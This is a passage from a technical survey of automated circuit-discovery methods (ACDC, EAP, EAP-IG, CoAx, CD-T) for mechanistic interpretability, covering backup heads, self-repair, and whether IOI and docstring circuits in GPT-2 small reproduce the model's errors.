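Let $x$ and $y$ be the outputs of two heads, each equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 when ablated, and let $f(x,y) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$. With both heads working, $f(1,1) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(-1) = 1$. Ablating one gives $f(0,1) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(0) = 1$, so the value of $f$ doesn't change. Ablating both gives $f(0,0) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1) = 0$.

If either of two heads is enough to keep the output at 1, removing the first head's edge changes nothing, so ACDC deletes it. With that edge gone, removing the second head's edge drops the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps it. Which head ends up in the circuit depends only on the order of the tests.

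EAP misses both heads. The gradient of $f$ with respect to either input is 1 where $x + y < 1$ and 0 where $x + y > 1$. EAP multiplies the gradient at the clean point (1, 1) by the change in activation. That gradient is 0, so each head scores 0.

Averaging the gradient along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) solves this problem. At the point $(t, t)$, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so

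$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(t,t)\, dt = \int_0^{1/2} 1\, dt = \frac{1}{2}$$

Each head gets a score of one half in absolute value, and the two scores add up to the whole change in the output. EAP-IG normally uses five steps, at $t$ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the gradient is non-zero only at the first two. Each head then gets 0.4, still enough to rank both above a component that does nothing. Saturated attention can produce similar flat gradients without any redundancy.

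Conmy and colleagues ran a similar test on a toy transformer with one layer and two heads, each of which output 1. ACDC recovered one of the two inputs. The older pruning technique, which ranks heads by estimated effect, recovered neither. Subnetwork probing recovered one, along with several extra nodes that the researchers could not fully explain. They noted that the toy case has many easy fixes, but it was less clear which would help in real language models.

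### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Which inputs a search finds also depends on the direction of patching. Most methods start with a clean run and corrupt parts of it, which researchers call noising. The alternative, denoising, starts with a corrupted run and restores clean activations. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, compared the two on three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes separately. With two inputs that are each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the outputs are:

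| Gate | Clean output | One input corrupted | Corrupted output | One input restored | Found in full by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: ReLU(x + y − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Noising |
| OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Denoising |
| ADDER: x + y | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Both |

Noising changes the output of the AND gate but not of the OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. A greedy search or a learned mask can still recover one input of the gate whose output doesn't change, while a gradient estimate such as EAP recovers none.

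A circuit needs every input of each AND and ADDER gate to reproduce the model's output, but only one input of each OR gate. A search that favours small circuits will therefore drop the other OR inputs, which leaves the circuit faithful but incomplete.

Chen and colleagues used this to sort the edges of real circuits. They ran ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning in both directions on GPT-2 small, and treated edges found only by noising as AND edges, edges found only by denoising as OR edges, and edges found by both as ADDER edges. They then removed one or two edges from each gate. In an example from the conference version of the paper, Chen and colleagues measured each gate's effect as a change in KL divergence:

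| Gate | Both edges kept | One edge removed | Both edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

The pattern closely matches the definitions, but the test is not fully independent because the researchers had sorted the edges by their responses to very similar interventions. The sorting also depends on the circuits' relative sizes. If one circuit is much larger than the other, some ADDER edges end up in the wrong group, so the researchers gave both circuits the same number of edges.

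They then combined noising and denoising in one search and compared the results with noising alone on three tasks: IOI, subject agreement (choosing "themselves" after "many girls"), and completing a year with a larger number. At equal size, removing the combined circuit did more damage than removing the noising circuit, so the combined circuit had captured more of what the model uses. The difference was largest for EAP, as the toy example predicts. The combined circuits were also clearly more faithful with EAP, but about as faithful as the noising circuits with ACDC and Edge Pruning.

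The combined search also made the results more stable. For each method, the researchers extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, noising alone produced more disagreements per pair than the combined search: about 22 more with ACDC, 90 more with Edge Pruning and 5 more with EAP. This fits the idea that ACDC and Edge Pruning pick one input of an OR gate largely by chance, whereas EAP consistently misses all of them.

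In the IOI circuits that ACDC found, the inputs of an OR gate nearly always came from heads of the same class. For example, several Induction Heads fed one S-Inhibition Head, and several S-Inhibition Heads fed one Backup Name Mover. AND gates usually combined different classes. The three Name Movers formed an ADDER gate at the output, which suggests that each contributes part of the result and does not simply duplicate the others. When a search omits one of several Induction Heads, an OR gate may therefore be the reason, even though Wang and colleagues never described those heads as backups.

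### Components on standby

In the OR gate above, both inputs are active on every clean prompt, but a backup head may be inactive until another head fails, which makes it harder to find. Suppose a signal $s$ is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A primary head outputs $p = s$, a later backup head outputs $b = \text{ReLU}(s - p)$, and the model's answer is $p + b$.

On the clean prompt, the primary head's output is $p = 1$ and the backup's is $b = 0$. On the corrupted prompt, both are 0. Because the backup's output is the same in both runs, swapping in its value from the other run changes nothing, whether by noising or denoising. EAP and EAP-IG multiply a gradient by the difference between the two outputs, which is 0, so the backup's edge to the answer scores 0 however they average the gradient. Yet ablating the primary head raises $b$ to 1 and leaves the answer unchanged.

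ACDC does not trigger the backup either. It cuts the edge from the primary head to the answer but keeps the edge from the primary head to the backup. The backup still receives $p = 1$, so it stays at 0.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proved a general version of this result. A fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score based on those quantities can tell them apart. Their own method, CoAx, measures each candidate $u$ twice, once with a set $S$ of primary heads present and once with it removed:

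$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits when $u$ alone is ablated, $\delta z_{u|S}$ is the change when $u$ is ablated after $S$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of the change, giving more weight to tokens to which the model assigns high probability. A high score means the component became more important after the primary heads were ablated.

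On IOI, Gong and colleagues removed the three Name Movers and tested how well different scores picked out the eight backup heads among the remaining 141. The table gives the area under the curve for each score, where 0.5 is chance.

| Score | Measured in | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Intact model | 0.581 |
| Ablating one head at a time | Intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method (AtP* with GradDrop) | Intact model | 0.665 |
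| Gradient | Model without Name Movers | 0.767 |
| CoAx | Both, compared | 0.941 |

EAP-IG did barely better than chance, although its averaging solves the simple OR gate. The backup heads apparently behave more like components on standby than like inputs to an OR gate. CoAx has an advantage in this test because Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads using the same knockout. The result also depends on removing the right heads. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the area under the curve fell to about 0.40.

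A further test confirmed that the heads CoAx selected compensate for removed Name Movers. With the Name Movers removed and the selected heads held at the outputs they had in the intact model, the logit difference fell sharply. Adding the selected heads to a circuit without backups lowered its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24. Someone still has to specify which primary heads to remove, so the method can extend a circuit but not find one from scratch.

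### Where the IOI circuits fail completeness tests

The naive 13-head circuit that Wang and colleagues built shows the same problem on real prompts. It is about as faithful as the full manual circuit, but once the Name Movers are removed, it has no heads left to copy the name, while the model still has backup heads that can. The naive circuit therefore did worse than the full circuit when the researchers removed whole classes of heads.

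The greedy search for the worst sets of heads found sets that broke each circuit. Wang and colleagues listed four that broke the full circuit. Each contains at least one Induction Head and one Previous Token Head, and only one set contains a backup head (11.2). One of the four consists of heads 2.2, 4.11, 5.5 and 10.7.

These sets suggest that the model has ways of detecting the repeated name that the 26 heads do not cover. If so, the manual circuit is missing components in its early layers, where the researchers did no knockout as thorough as the one that revealed the Backup Name Movers. The sets alone cannot show which components are missing.

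### Self-repair in other models

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and it is common in language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. They ablated one layer at a time and measured how each later layer's direct effect on the answer changed. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the score of the top answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

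The team had originally wanted to automate ablation with an algorithm similar to ACDC, but self-repair made this difficult. Ablating a component measures both its importance and how well the rest of the model compensates for its loss, so an important component can look minor. McGrath and colleagues pointed out that compensation is usually incomplete, which leaves some signal for an automated search.

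The Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied repaired itself even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout caused self-repair, since it could reward a network for having spare components. The Chinchilla result shows that dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it may still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training might sometimes break components by accident, which would have a similar effect.

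Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the study of self-repair to single heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers across several model families, but its size varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

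Rushing and Nanda also found that the Backup Name Movers sometimes move names in ordinary text while the model is intact. When they gave these heads the input that the Name Movers normally receive, the backup heads began to move names on IOI. The two classes may respond to the same signal, with the earlier heads usually acting on it first. In that case, "backup" describes a head's role on IOI prompts rather than a separate kind of head.

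### Real backups and side effects of ablation

Some self-repair involves no component taking over a task. Before a transformer computes its logits, a layer norm divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that grows with the size of the stream. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller too and everything else counts for more. Rushing and Nanda wrote the effect of ablating a head in the last layer as

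$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose that the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, and more than half of the damage has disappeared although no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimated that layer norm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they regarded this as a rough indication. The same rescaling would matter less for the IOI metric, since raising a logit difference of 3.56 by 2% adds only 0.07.

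A second side effect of ablating a head is that later components stop offsetting its output. If one head adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda traced much of the repair in late MLPs to small sets of neurons that behave this way, although the neurons differed between prompts. On IOI, the suppression heads 10.7 and 11.10 likewise subtract less when researchers ablate the Name Movers.

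Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argued that this second effect explains self-repair in general. Instead of only removing a signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (intact) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the answer. They found that a straight line fitted most of the results:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

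A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, which contributes more to the right answer as the signal weakens. If a component switched on only when the signal became very weak, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. In four models that judged whether statements were true or false, 68 of the 81 components tested had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights. Layer norm explained at most 4.5% of the repair checked. That is far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but the two studies used different text, and one ablated one or two neurons while the other ablated whole heads.

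This account can fit Gong and colleagues' finding that scores from the intact model miss the backup heads. In the intact model $\lambda$ is 1, so a component's contribution is $\text{own}_r + \gamma_r$. If $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.5, the contribution is 0 and the component looks irrelevant. Once the signal is neutral, the component contributes 0.5. It follows the same rule in both cases, but a search of the intact model would leave it out.

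Ahmad and colleagues claim a straight line only for signals between intact and fully reversed, and three of the ten IOI heads did not fit it. They also selected the components in the true-or-false task by the words that their weights promote or suppress, so the share of counterweights may differ in the rest of the model.

### When leaving out a redundant component is an error

If two heads feed an OR gate and both are active on ordinary prompts, a circuit that contains only one of them misdescribes the model, even if the circuit is faithful. The omission is an artifact of the search order or the random seed, and a different run could have kept the other head instead.

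A head that contributes nothing until another head is knocked out plays no part in how the intact model gets from the prompt to "Mary", so someone studying that computation can reasonably leave it out. The manual circuit includes such heads because Wang and colleagues also studied what happens after a knockout. Leaving them out becomes an error when someone uses the circuit to predict the effect of an ablation, or assumes that removing the circuit will remove the behaviour.

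The actual backup heads do not fully match either case. CD-T's ranking of 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10 suggests that these three heads have some effect in the intact model, so a search that drops them has probably missed a small contribution. Rushing and Nanda expected self-repair to cause the most problems for such borderline components, because the most important ones can usually be identified even when the model partly compensates for their loss.

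Heads 9.0 and 9.7 may not belong in the manual circuit. They were included because of an arbitrary cut-off, and their outputs cannot respond to the loss of the Name Movers, so a search that leaves them out has not necessarily missed a backup.

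## Extra attention heads that automated searches add

Automated searches also select attention heads that the manual circuit lacks. An added head may be one that the manual analysis missed, but a low threshold or a different metric can also make a search include a head that matters little for the task. The docstring circuit has the clearest cases, because the researchers who found it later added heads to their own list. Most of the heads that searches add to the IOI circuit have no known role. Researchers discovered the roles of the others by studying prompts on which GPT-2 small picks the wrong name.

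### Heads gained and lost in the docstring circuit

*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) examines how a small language model completes a docstring, the text that documents a Python function. The model has four layers with eight attention heads each and no MLPs. A typical prompt defines a function with the arguments "files", "obj", "state", "size", "shape" and "option", then describes "state" and "size" on separate lines. The next line should describe "shape", which follows "size" in the definition. The usual metric is the logit of the correct argument minus the highest logit of any wrong one.

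Their first circuit had eight heads. They warned that it recovered at most half of the model's performance and that they had not followed up a number of leads. They also found that adding three more heads (1.0, 0.1 and 2.3) improved the circuit.

Two automated searches have since covered the same task. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with KL divergence and a threshold of $\tau = 0.095$ and found a circuit of 34 edges. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used their own method, CD-T, in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*. CD-T splits a head's output into its average over corrupted prompts and the deviation from that average, then follows the deviation through the model's equations to measure how much of it reaches a target, such as the output or a later head. The table shows which heads each circuit contains.

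| Head | First manual circuit | Extended manual circuit | ACDC, τ = 0.095 | CD-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.4, 3.0, 3.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1.2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.2, 0.4 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 1.0 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1, 2.3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.0 | No | No | No | Yes |

Both searches selected head 1.0, which was missing from the first manual circuit. The researchers who built that circuit also added the head to their extended circuit. They knew that it improved performance, but ACDC was the first to show where it connects to the other heads. On prompts that the model answers correctly, Hsu and colleagues measured a logit score of 2.88 for the original eight-head circuit, 3.52 for the extended circuit and 3.66 for the full model. The three extra heads together close about four-fifths of the difference between the eight-head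 circuit and the full model, but these figures do not separate the effect of 1.0 from that of the other two.

Heads 0.2 and 0.4 should not have been in the manual circuit for the docstring task. According to Conmy and colleagues, they are not relevant on the docstring prompts, and the original researchers had added them by hand. Heimersheim is also an author of the ACDC paper, so this correction comes partly from someone who built the original circuit. CD-T left out the same two heads, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because both searches used corrupted prompts with random argument names, so neither could detect a head that does the same work whatever the names are.

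ACDC left out head 1.2 because of the threshold used. Heimersheim and Janiak regarded the head as a supporting one that the circuit could do without. ACDC recovered it when Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.005, and again when they used logit difference with a threshold of 0.067. CD-T also found it.

The other disagreements are harder to settle. ACDC kept head 2.0 at a threshold high enough to exclude 1.2, which suggests that 2.0 has a fairly large effect and that CD-T missed it. CD-T and the manual analysis both support including heads 0.1 and 2.3, so ACDC probably dropped them because their effects are small. Only CD-T selected head 0.0, and nobody has given it a role.

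The two small circuits agree on the main heads, but both perform poorly. Conmy and colleagues reconstructed the manual circuit with 37 edges and compared it with ACDC's, which had 34. The average logit difference was 0.48 for the full model, −1.6 for the manual circuit and −1.7 for ACDC's, so both circuits usually gave some wrong argument a higher score than the right one. Allowing all 464 edges among the eight manual heads raised the average only to −0.62, while an ACDC circuit with 258 edges reached 0.58. The first manual circuit was therefore probably missing heads as well as edges, which fits its authors' warning.

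The extended manual circuit has a different weakness. Its average score is close to the model's, but Hsu and colleagues found that it answered only 66% of the prompts correctly, while the model answered all of them correctly.

### Heads outside the manual IOI circuit

Besides the negative heads, ACDC's low-threshold run on IOI ($\tau = 0.00398$) kept several heads that are not among the 26 in the manual circuit, including 9.2 and 11.11. Conmy and colleagues don't give a role for either.

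The order of the model's layers limits what these heads can affect. Head 11.11 is in the last layer, so it can affect the output only directly or through the final MLP. Head 9.2 cannot affect the Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 because they are in the same layer, but it could influence 10.0 or the negative heads.

ACDC may keep such heads partly because KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model has three possible outputs, Mary, John and one other word, with logits of 3, 0 and 3. A head that adds 1 to the logits of both names has no effect on the logit difference between them, but removing it lowers Mary's probability from 49% to 27%. The KL divergence is then about 0.12, roughly 30 times the threshold of 0.00398. A head that makes the model more likely to produce some name could therefore enter ACDC's circuit even though Wang and colleagues, who measured logit difference, had no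 reason to include it. No one has shown that head 9.2 or 11.11 works this way.

Another possibility is that heads 9.2 and 11.11 have very small effects. At this threshold, ACDC keeps an edge even if removing it adds only 0.004 to the KL divergence, while the reconstructed manual circuit has a divergence of 0.44 from the full model. The search also used 50 prompts from a single template, so it could have picked up features specific to that template. Without a test on other templates or a traced connection to a known head, neither head is good evidence of a gap in the manual circuit.

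CD-T added head 5.10. Hsu and colleagues measured how much each head at S2 contributes to the S-Inhibition Heads. They found three of the four Induction Heads in the manual circuit (5.5, 5.8 and 5.9), but found 5.10 instead of the fourth, 6.9. They called this a minor disagreement and did not investigate what 5.10 does.

Differences between CD-T and path patching could explain the disagreement over head 5.10. Path patching isolates a head's direct effect on its receiver, whereas CD-T combines direct and indirect effects in one score, so some of 5.10's score could come from its influence on heads in layer 6. Hsu and colleagues also found that typical scores can differ between layers, and their algorithm corrects for this by dividing each score by its layer's average. That correction can change how a head in layer 5 ranks against one in layer 6. A path-patching test of 5.10 would show whether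 it has a direct effect.

Hsu and colleagues noticed further candidates among the heads at END that influence the Name Movers, the same group in which they found the S-Inhibition Heads. They noticed others among the heads at S1+1 that influence the Induction Heads. They show these candidates in plots but do not name them. Their printed list of the manual circuit contains 11.0 where Wang and colleagues have 11.10. If Hsu and colleagues used that list for scoring, they would have counted the negative head 11.10 as a false positive when a search correctly found it.

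Other overlap studies report more added components but give little detail about them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) selected 40 heads for IOI. The manual circuit has 26, so at least 14 of the selected heads are outside it. The researchers trained a small network to compress head outputs into discrete codes, then looked for heads whose codes occurred on real IOI prompts but not on corrupted ones. Because this method doesn't use ablation, it can select a head whose output changes between the two kinds of prompt even if no later component uses the change. Some of the extra heads may therefore carry information about the task without contributing to the answer.

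The 40-head circuit had a logit difference of 3.62, which is closer to the model's 3.55 than the manual circuit's 4.11 is. This does not show that the extra heads matter individually, especially as O'Neill and Bui chose the circuit's size to maximise its overlap with the manual list.

O'Neill and Bui also tested the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Their search selected 29 heads, compared with nine in the manual circuit they used as a reference. Some of the added heads are in layers 10 and 11, where MLPs do the computation according to the manual analysis. O'Neill and Bui thought these heads might be useful but were not sure.

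O'Neill and Bui's diagram shows 10.7 and 11.10 among the late heads, and both suppress copying in ordinary text. Repeating "17" would be wrong in the example, so these heads might help by lowering the score of "17". That would be the opposite of their effect on IOI, but O'Neill and Bui did not test it.

*S3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports what percentage of the manual IOI circuit each search recovers but names no added heads. Its method learns which components to keep and classifies each one by whether it transforms information or passes it on. The method's IOI circuits in GPT-2 had 76 components on average, so typically at least 50 were not in the manual circuit. Some of these may be single MLP neurons, which the method can also select. Without a list of the components, readers cannot tell which additions deserve further study.

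### Wrong answers that the IOI circuit does not reproduce

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits make the same mistakes as the model. They gave GPT-2 small 100,000 IOI prompts and compared only the scores of the two names. The model scored the wrong name, the subject, higher on 884 prompts. They then measured how often a circuit made the same choice as the model, separately for the prompts the model got right and those it got wrong.

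The model makes so few errors that they barely affect an average over all prompts. A circuit that always chose the correct name would agree with the model on more than 99% of prompts while reproducing none of its mistakes.

The next table gives results for IOI. In all but the last column, Zhang and colleagues replaced activations outside the circuit with averages over three-name prompts. In the last column, they used activations from one randomly chosen three-name prompt, a method called resampling. Faithfulness is normalised so that 1 is a perfect match.

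| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong | Agreement when the model is wrong (resampling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 17.6% |

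Random guessing between the two names would reproduce half of the model's errors. The manual circuit reproduced 15.2%. It produced the correct name on about 85% of the prompts where the model failed, and is better at the task than the model it is supposed to explain.

The manual circuit's higher figure with resampling overstates the improvement, because its agreement with the model on prompts that the model gets right fell to 91.2%. The replacement activations made the circuit's choices less reliable in general. Zhang and colleagues also replaced each excluded component with a constant trained to bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's, and the manual circuit then reproduced only 10.0% of errors.

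The manual circuit agrees with the model's correct answers far more often than with its errors, and close calls do not explain the difference. If the model barely prefers the wrong name, a small difference between circuit and model can reverse the choice. To test whether this was the cause, Zhang and colleagues matched 805 of the 884 errors with correct answers that the model gave by a similar margin. On the matched prompts, the manual circuit agreed with 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the wrong ones.

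### Automated circuits also miss most errors

The heads and edges that the standard automated searches added did not solve this problem. ACDC and Edge Pruning reproduced fewer errors than the manual circuit, although both are designed to match the model's full output distribution. EAP-IG did better, but its circuit still reproduced fewer than half of the errors despite containing about a fifth of the model's edges.

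In a separate ACDC experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in the KL divergence. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. A search on 500 errors and 500 correct answers gave a similar trade-off, with 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on correct answers.

In other models too, the rarity of errors cannot fully explain why circuits reproduce them less often than correct answers. On hard multiple-choice science questions, errors made up 38% of the examples that EAP-IG used to find circuits in Gemma-2 2B. Yet a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Small margins between answers mattered more on these questions than on IOI. In Llama-3.1 8B, a circuit with 2% of the edges agreed with 80.0% of all correct answers, 54.9% of errors,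 and only 46.7% of the correct answers with margins as small as those on errors.

One exception is a 500-edge EAP-IG circuit for the docstring task, which reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers under mean ablation. The manual eight-head circuit reproduced 35.8% of errors and 77.1% of correct answers. The docstring model is wrong on about 35% of prompts, so errors make up a large part of the behavior a search is meant to match. The EAP-IG result shows that a circuit can reproduce errors as well as correct answers, although this one fails to match the model on about a third of each.

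### Adding 63 head positions to the manual circuit

Zhang and colleagues searched for additions that would make the manual IOI circuit reproduce the model's errors. They treated each head at each token position as a separate node. With all 144 heads and 25 kinds of position, there were 3,574 possible additions to the original 26 nodes. MLPs remained active throughout, as in the original study.

Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the program proceeded in steps:

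1. Give each omitted node a gate that can move its output from the average towards its actual value, and use gradients to estimate which gates would most improve agreement with the model.
2. Add the most promising nodes singly, in pairs and in larger groups, and run each resulting circuit on all the training prompts.
3. Keep the group with the best score, then check whether the circuit can do without any nodes it added earlier.

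The score for a circuit $C$, compared with the manual circuit $C_0$, was

$$J(C) = A_{err}(C) - 8\left[A_{ok}(C_0) - A_{ok}(C) - 0.005\right]_+ - \lambda P(C)$$

Here $A_{err}$ and $A_{ok}$ are the rates of agreement with the model's wrong and right answers. The bracket counts only when it is positive, so the score penalises only the part of a loss on correct answers that exceeds half a percentage point. $P(C)$ is the average number of added nodes per prompt, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. After the search, the researchers used separate validation prompts to choose a small extension that kept at least 90% of the best improvement.

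The final extension has 63 nodes, which more than triples the size of the circuit. Zhang and colleagues tested the extended circuit on 26,000 held-out prompts. On the 225 prompts that the model got wrong, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, a gain of 137 prompts. On the prompts that the model got right, agreement fell from 99.34% to 98.93%, a loss of 106 prompts. The net gain was only 31 prompts, so adding these nodes would have barely raised the score in a search that rewards average agreement.

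Two controls tested simpler explanations for the gain:

- Random extensions with a matching structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of errors, with a median of 29.3%. Adding nodes of this kind thus recovers some errors whichever ones they are, but even the best random set fell far short of the selected one.
- A constant bias towards the subject's name tested whether the extension simply made the circuit choose that name more often. Zhang and colleagues set the bias so that agreement on correct answers matched the extension's 98.93%. It reproduced only 20.4% of errors, so the selected nodes carry information about which prompts the model will get wrong.

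The improvement also held up under resampling, with agreement rising from 40.9% to 60.9% on errors and from 91.4% to 97.7% on correct answers. The search had used averages for ablation, so this result is good evidence that it did not merely exploit that method. It is less certain that the loss on correct answers is small. On a fresh set of 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the half-point limit the researchers had set.

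### How object words change the answer

Zhang and colleagues then examined the 137 newly reproduced errors to see how the added nodes produced them. The main route starts with words unrelated to the names. In one example, "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the correct answer is Sara, but GPT-2 ranks Courtney higher.

The word "bone" comes after S2, so it cannot change the information about the repeated name that the S-Inhibition Heads read at S2. But if other heads bring information about the object to the end of the sentence, it can change how the S-Inhibition Heads there read from S2. The manual circuit blocks this influence because it replaces the outputs of those other heads with averages over prompts with many different objects.

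To test the route, Zhang and colleagues compared what the S-Inhibition Heads received from S2 in the extended circuit and in the manual one. They inserted the difference into the queries of the manual circuit's Name Movers, including the negative and backup ones, and left the keys and values unchanged. This change alone made the manual circuit give the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts, so heads already in the circuit can produce the error if they receive the right inputs.

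A second experiment tested whether the object was responsible. The researchers ran the same prompts with the object replaced by "snack", so "gave a bone to" became "gave a snack to". They took the information that the added heads obtained from the object position in these runs and inserted it into the extended circuit while it processed the original prompt, keeping the attention weights the same. The circuit switched to the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts.

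Holding the S-Inhibition Heads at their earlier outputs in a repeat of the experiment removed 68 of the 107 corrections. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through these heads, but the other 39 corrections must involve another path. The experiment does not show which difference between a bone and a snack changes the answer.

This result partly answers the question Wang and colleagues left open of what determines the S-Inhibition Heads' attention patterns. Object words are evidently one influence, at least on some prompts that the model gets wrong.

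### How first-layer heads change the recipient's name

The other route affects the Name Movers' attention to the correct name. At the IO position, where the recipient's name appears, the extension restored five heads from the first layer: 0.1 and 0.10, along with 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. Their outputs, together with those of later MLPs, change the keys that the Name Movers compare with their queries to determine where to attend.

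Zhang and colleagues copied the Name Movers' keys at the IO position from the extended circuit into the manual one. This change alone reproduced the wrong answer on 35 of the 137 prompts. Copying the keys only at the two occurrences of the subject, or only at the remaining positions, did not reproduce it on any prompt. In one example where the correct name was Katie, the copied keys made a Name Mover attend less to "Katie" and a Negative Name Mover attend more to it. Both changes favoured the wrong name, Vanessa.

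The 120 prompts from the S-Inhibition test and the 35 from the key test add up to 155, which is 18 more than 137. At least 18 prompts must therefore respond to either change on its own, so the two routes do not cause separate sets of errors.

Two of the five first-layer heads, 0.1 and 0.10, were already in the manual circuit as Duplicate Token Heads. The manual circuit keeps them only at S2 and ablates them at the IO position, so it had omitted a position for these two heads. The other three heads, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, are not in the manual circuit at any position.

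A list of added heads would omit 0.1 and 0.10 because both circuits contain them, even though one circuit includes them at token positions where the other does not. Searches that merge token positions cannot detect this difference.

### Whether the additions show a gap in the manual circuit

The manual circuit has a gap if its purpose is to explain which name GPT-2 chooses, because it removes the influence of object words and of early processing of the recipient's name, both of which can change that choice. The model's failures are relevant even if Wang and colleagues wanted to explain how it identifies the indirect object, since they tested how well the circuit matches the model's behaviour across all prompts, including those the model gets wrong. The S-Inhibition Heads and Name Movers that produce correct answers also take part in the errors, which makes it hard to attribute correct answers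 and errors to separate mechanisms.

The evidence for the two traced routes is stronger than the evidence for each of the 63 nodes. Zhang and colleagues selected the nodes as a group for their effect on errors, and a different search might have found another group that works as well. Their counts also come from experiments in the manual circuit and its extension, where many of the model's other heads were ablated. The same changes might have smaller effects in the intact model, where more heads can compensate. Even with the added nodes, the circuit failed to reproduce 56 of the 225 errors in the held-out test.

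Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusions to this reference circuit and the extension they found for it. They do not claim that the same mechanisms cause errors in other circuits or tasks, or to have a general way to recover omitted computations. They recommend reporting agreement on correct answers separately from agreement on wrong ones. They regard success on both as necessary but not sufficient. A circuit could produce the same wrong name as the model for a different reason.

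## MLPs that manual accounts left unexamined

In Zhang and colleagues' study of IOI errors, MLPs helped pass the restored name information to the Name Movers. Since the manual circuit includes only heads, MLPs are the most predictable additions to it. They are also weaker evidence against the manual account than extra heads are.

### Why searches add MLPs on IOI

When Wang and colleagues ran their 26 heads as a circuit, they ablated the other heads but left all 12 MLPs active. In an automated search, an MLP contributes only if the search keeps edges into and out of it. By that standard, the manual circuit has 38 working components instead of 26.

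In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues knocked out MLPs to see how much the task depends on them. Removing the first MLP (MLP 0) reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model preferred the wrong name. Removing any other single MLP made little difference, but removing all eleven later MLPs together lowered the logit difference from about 3.6 to −1.1.

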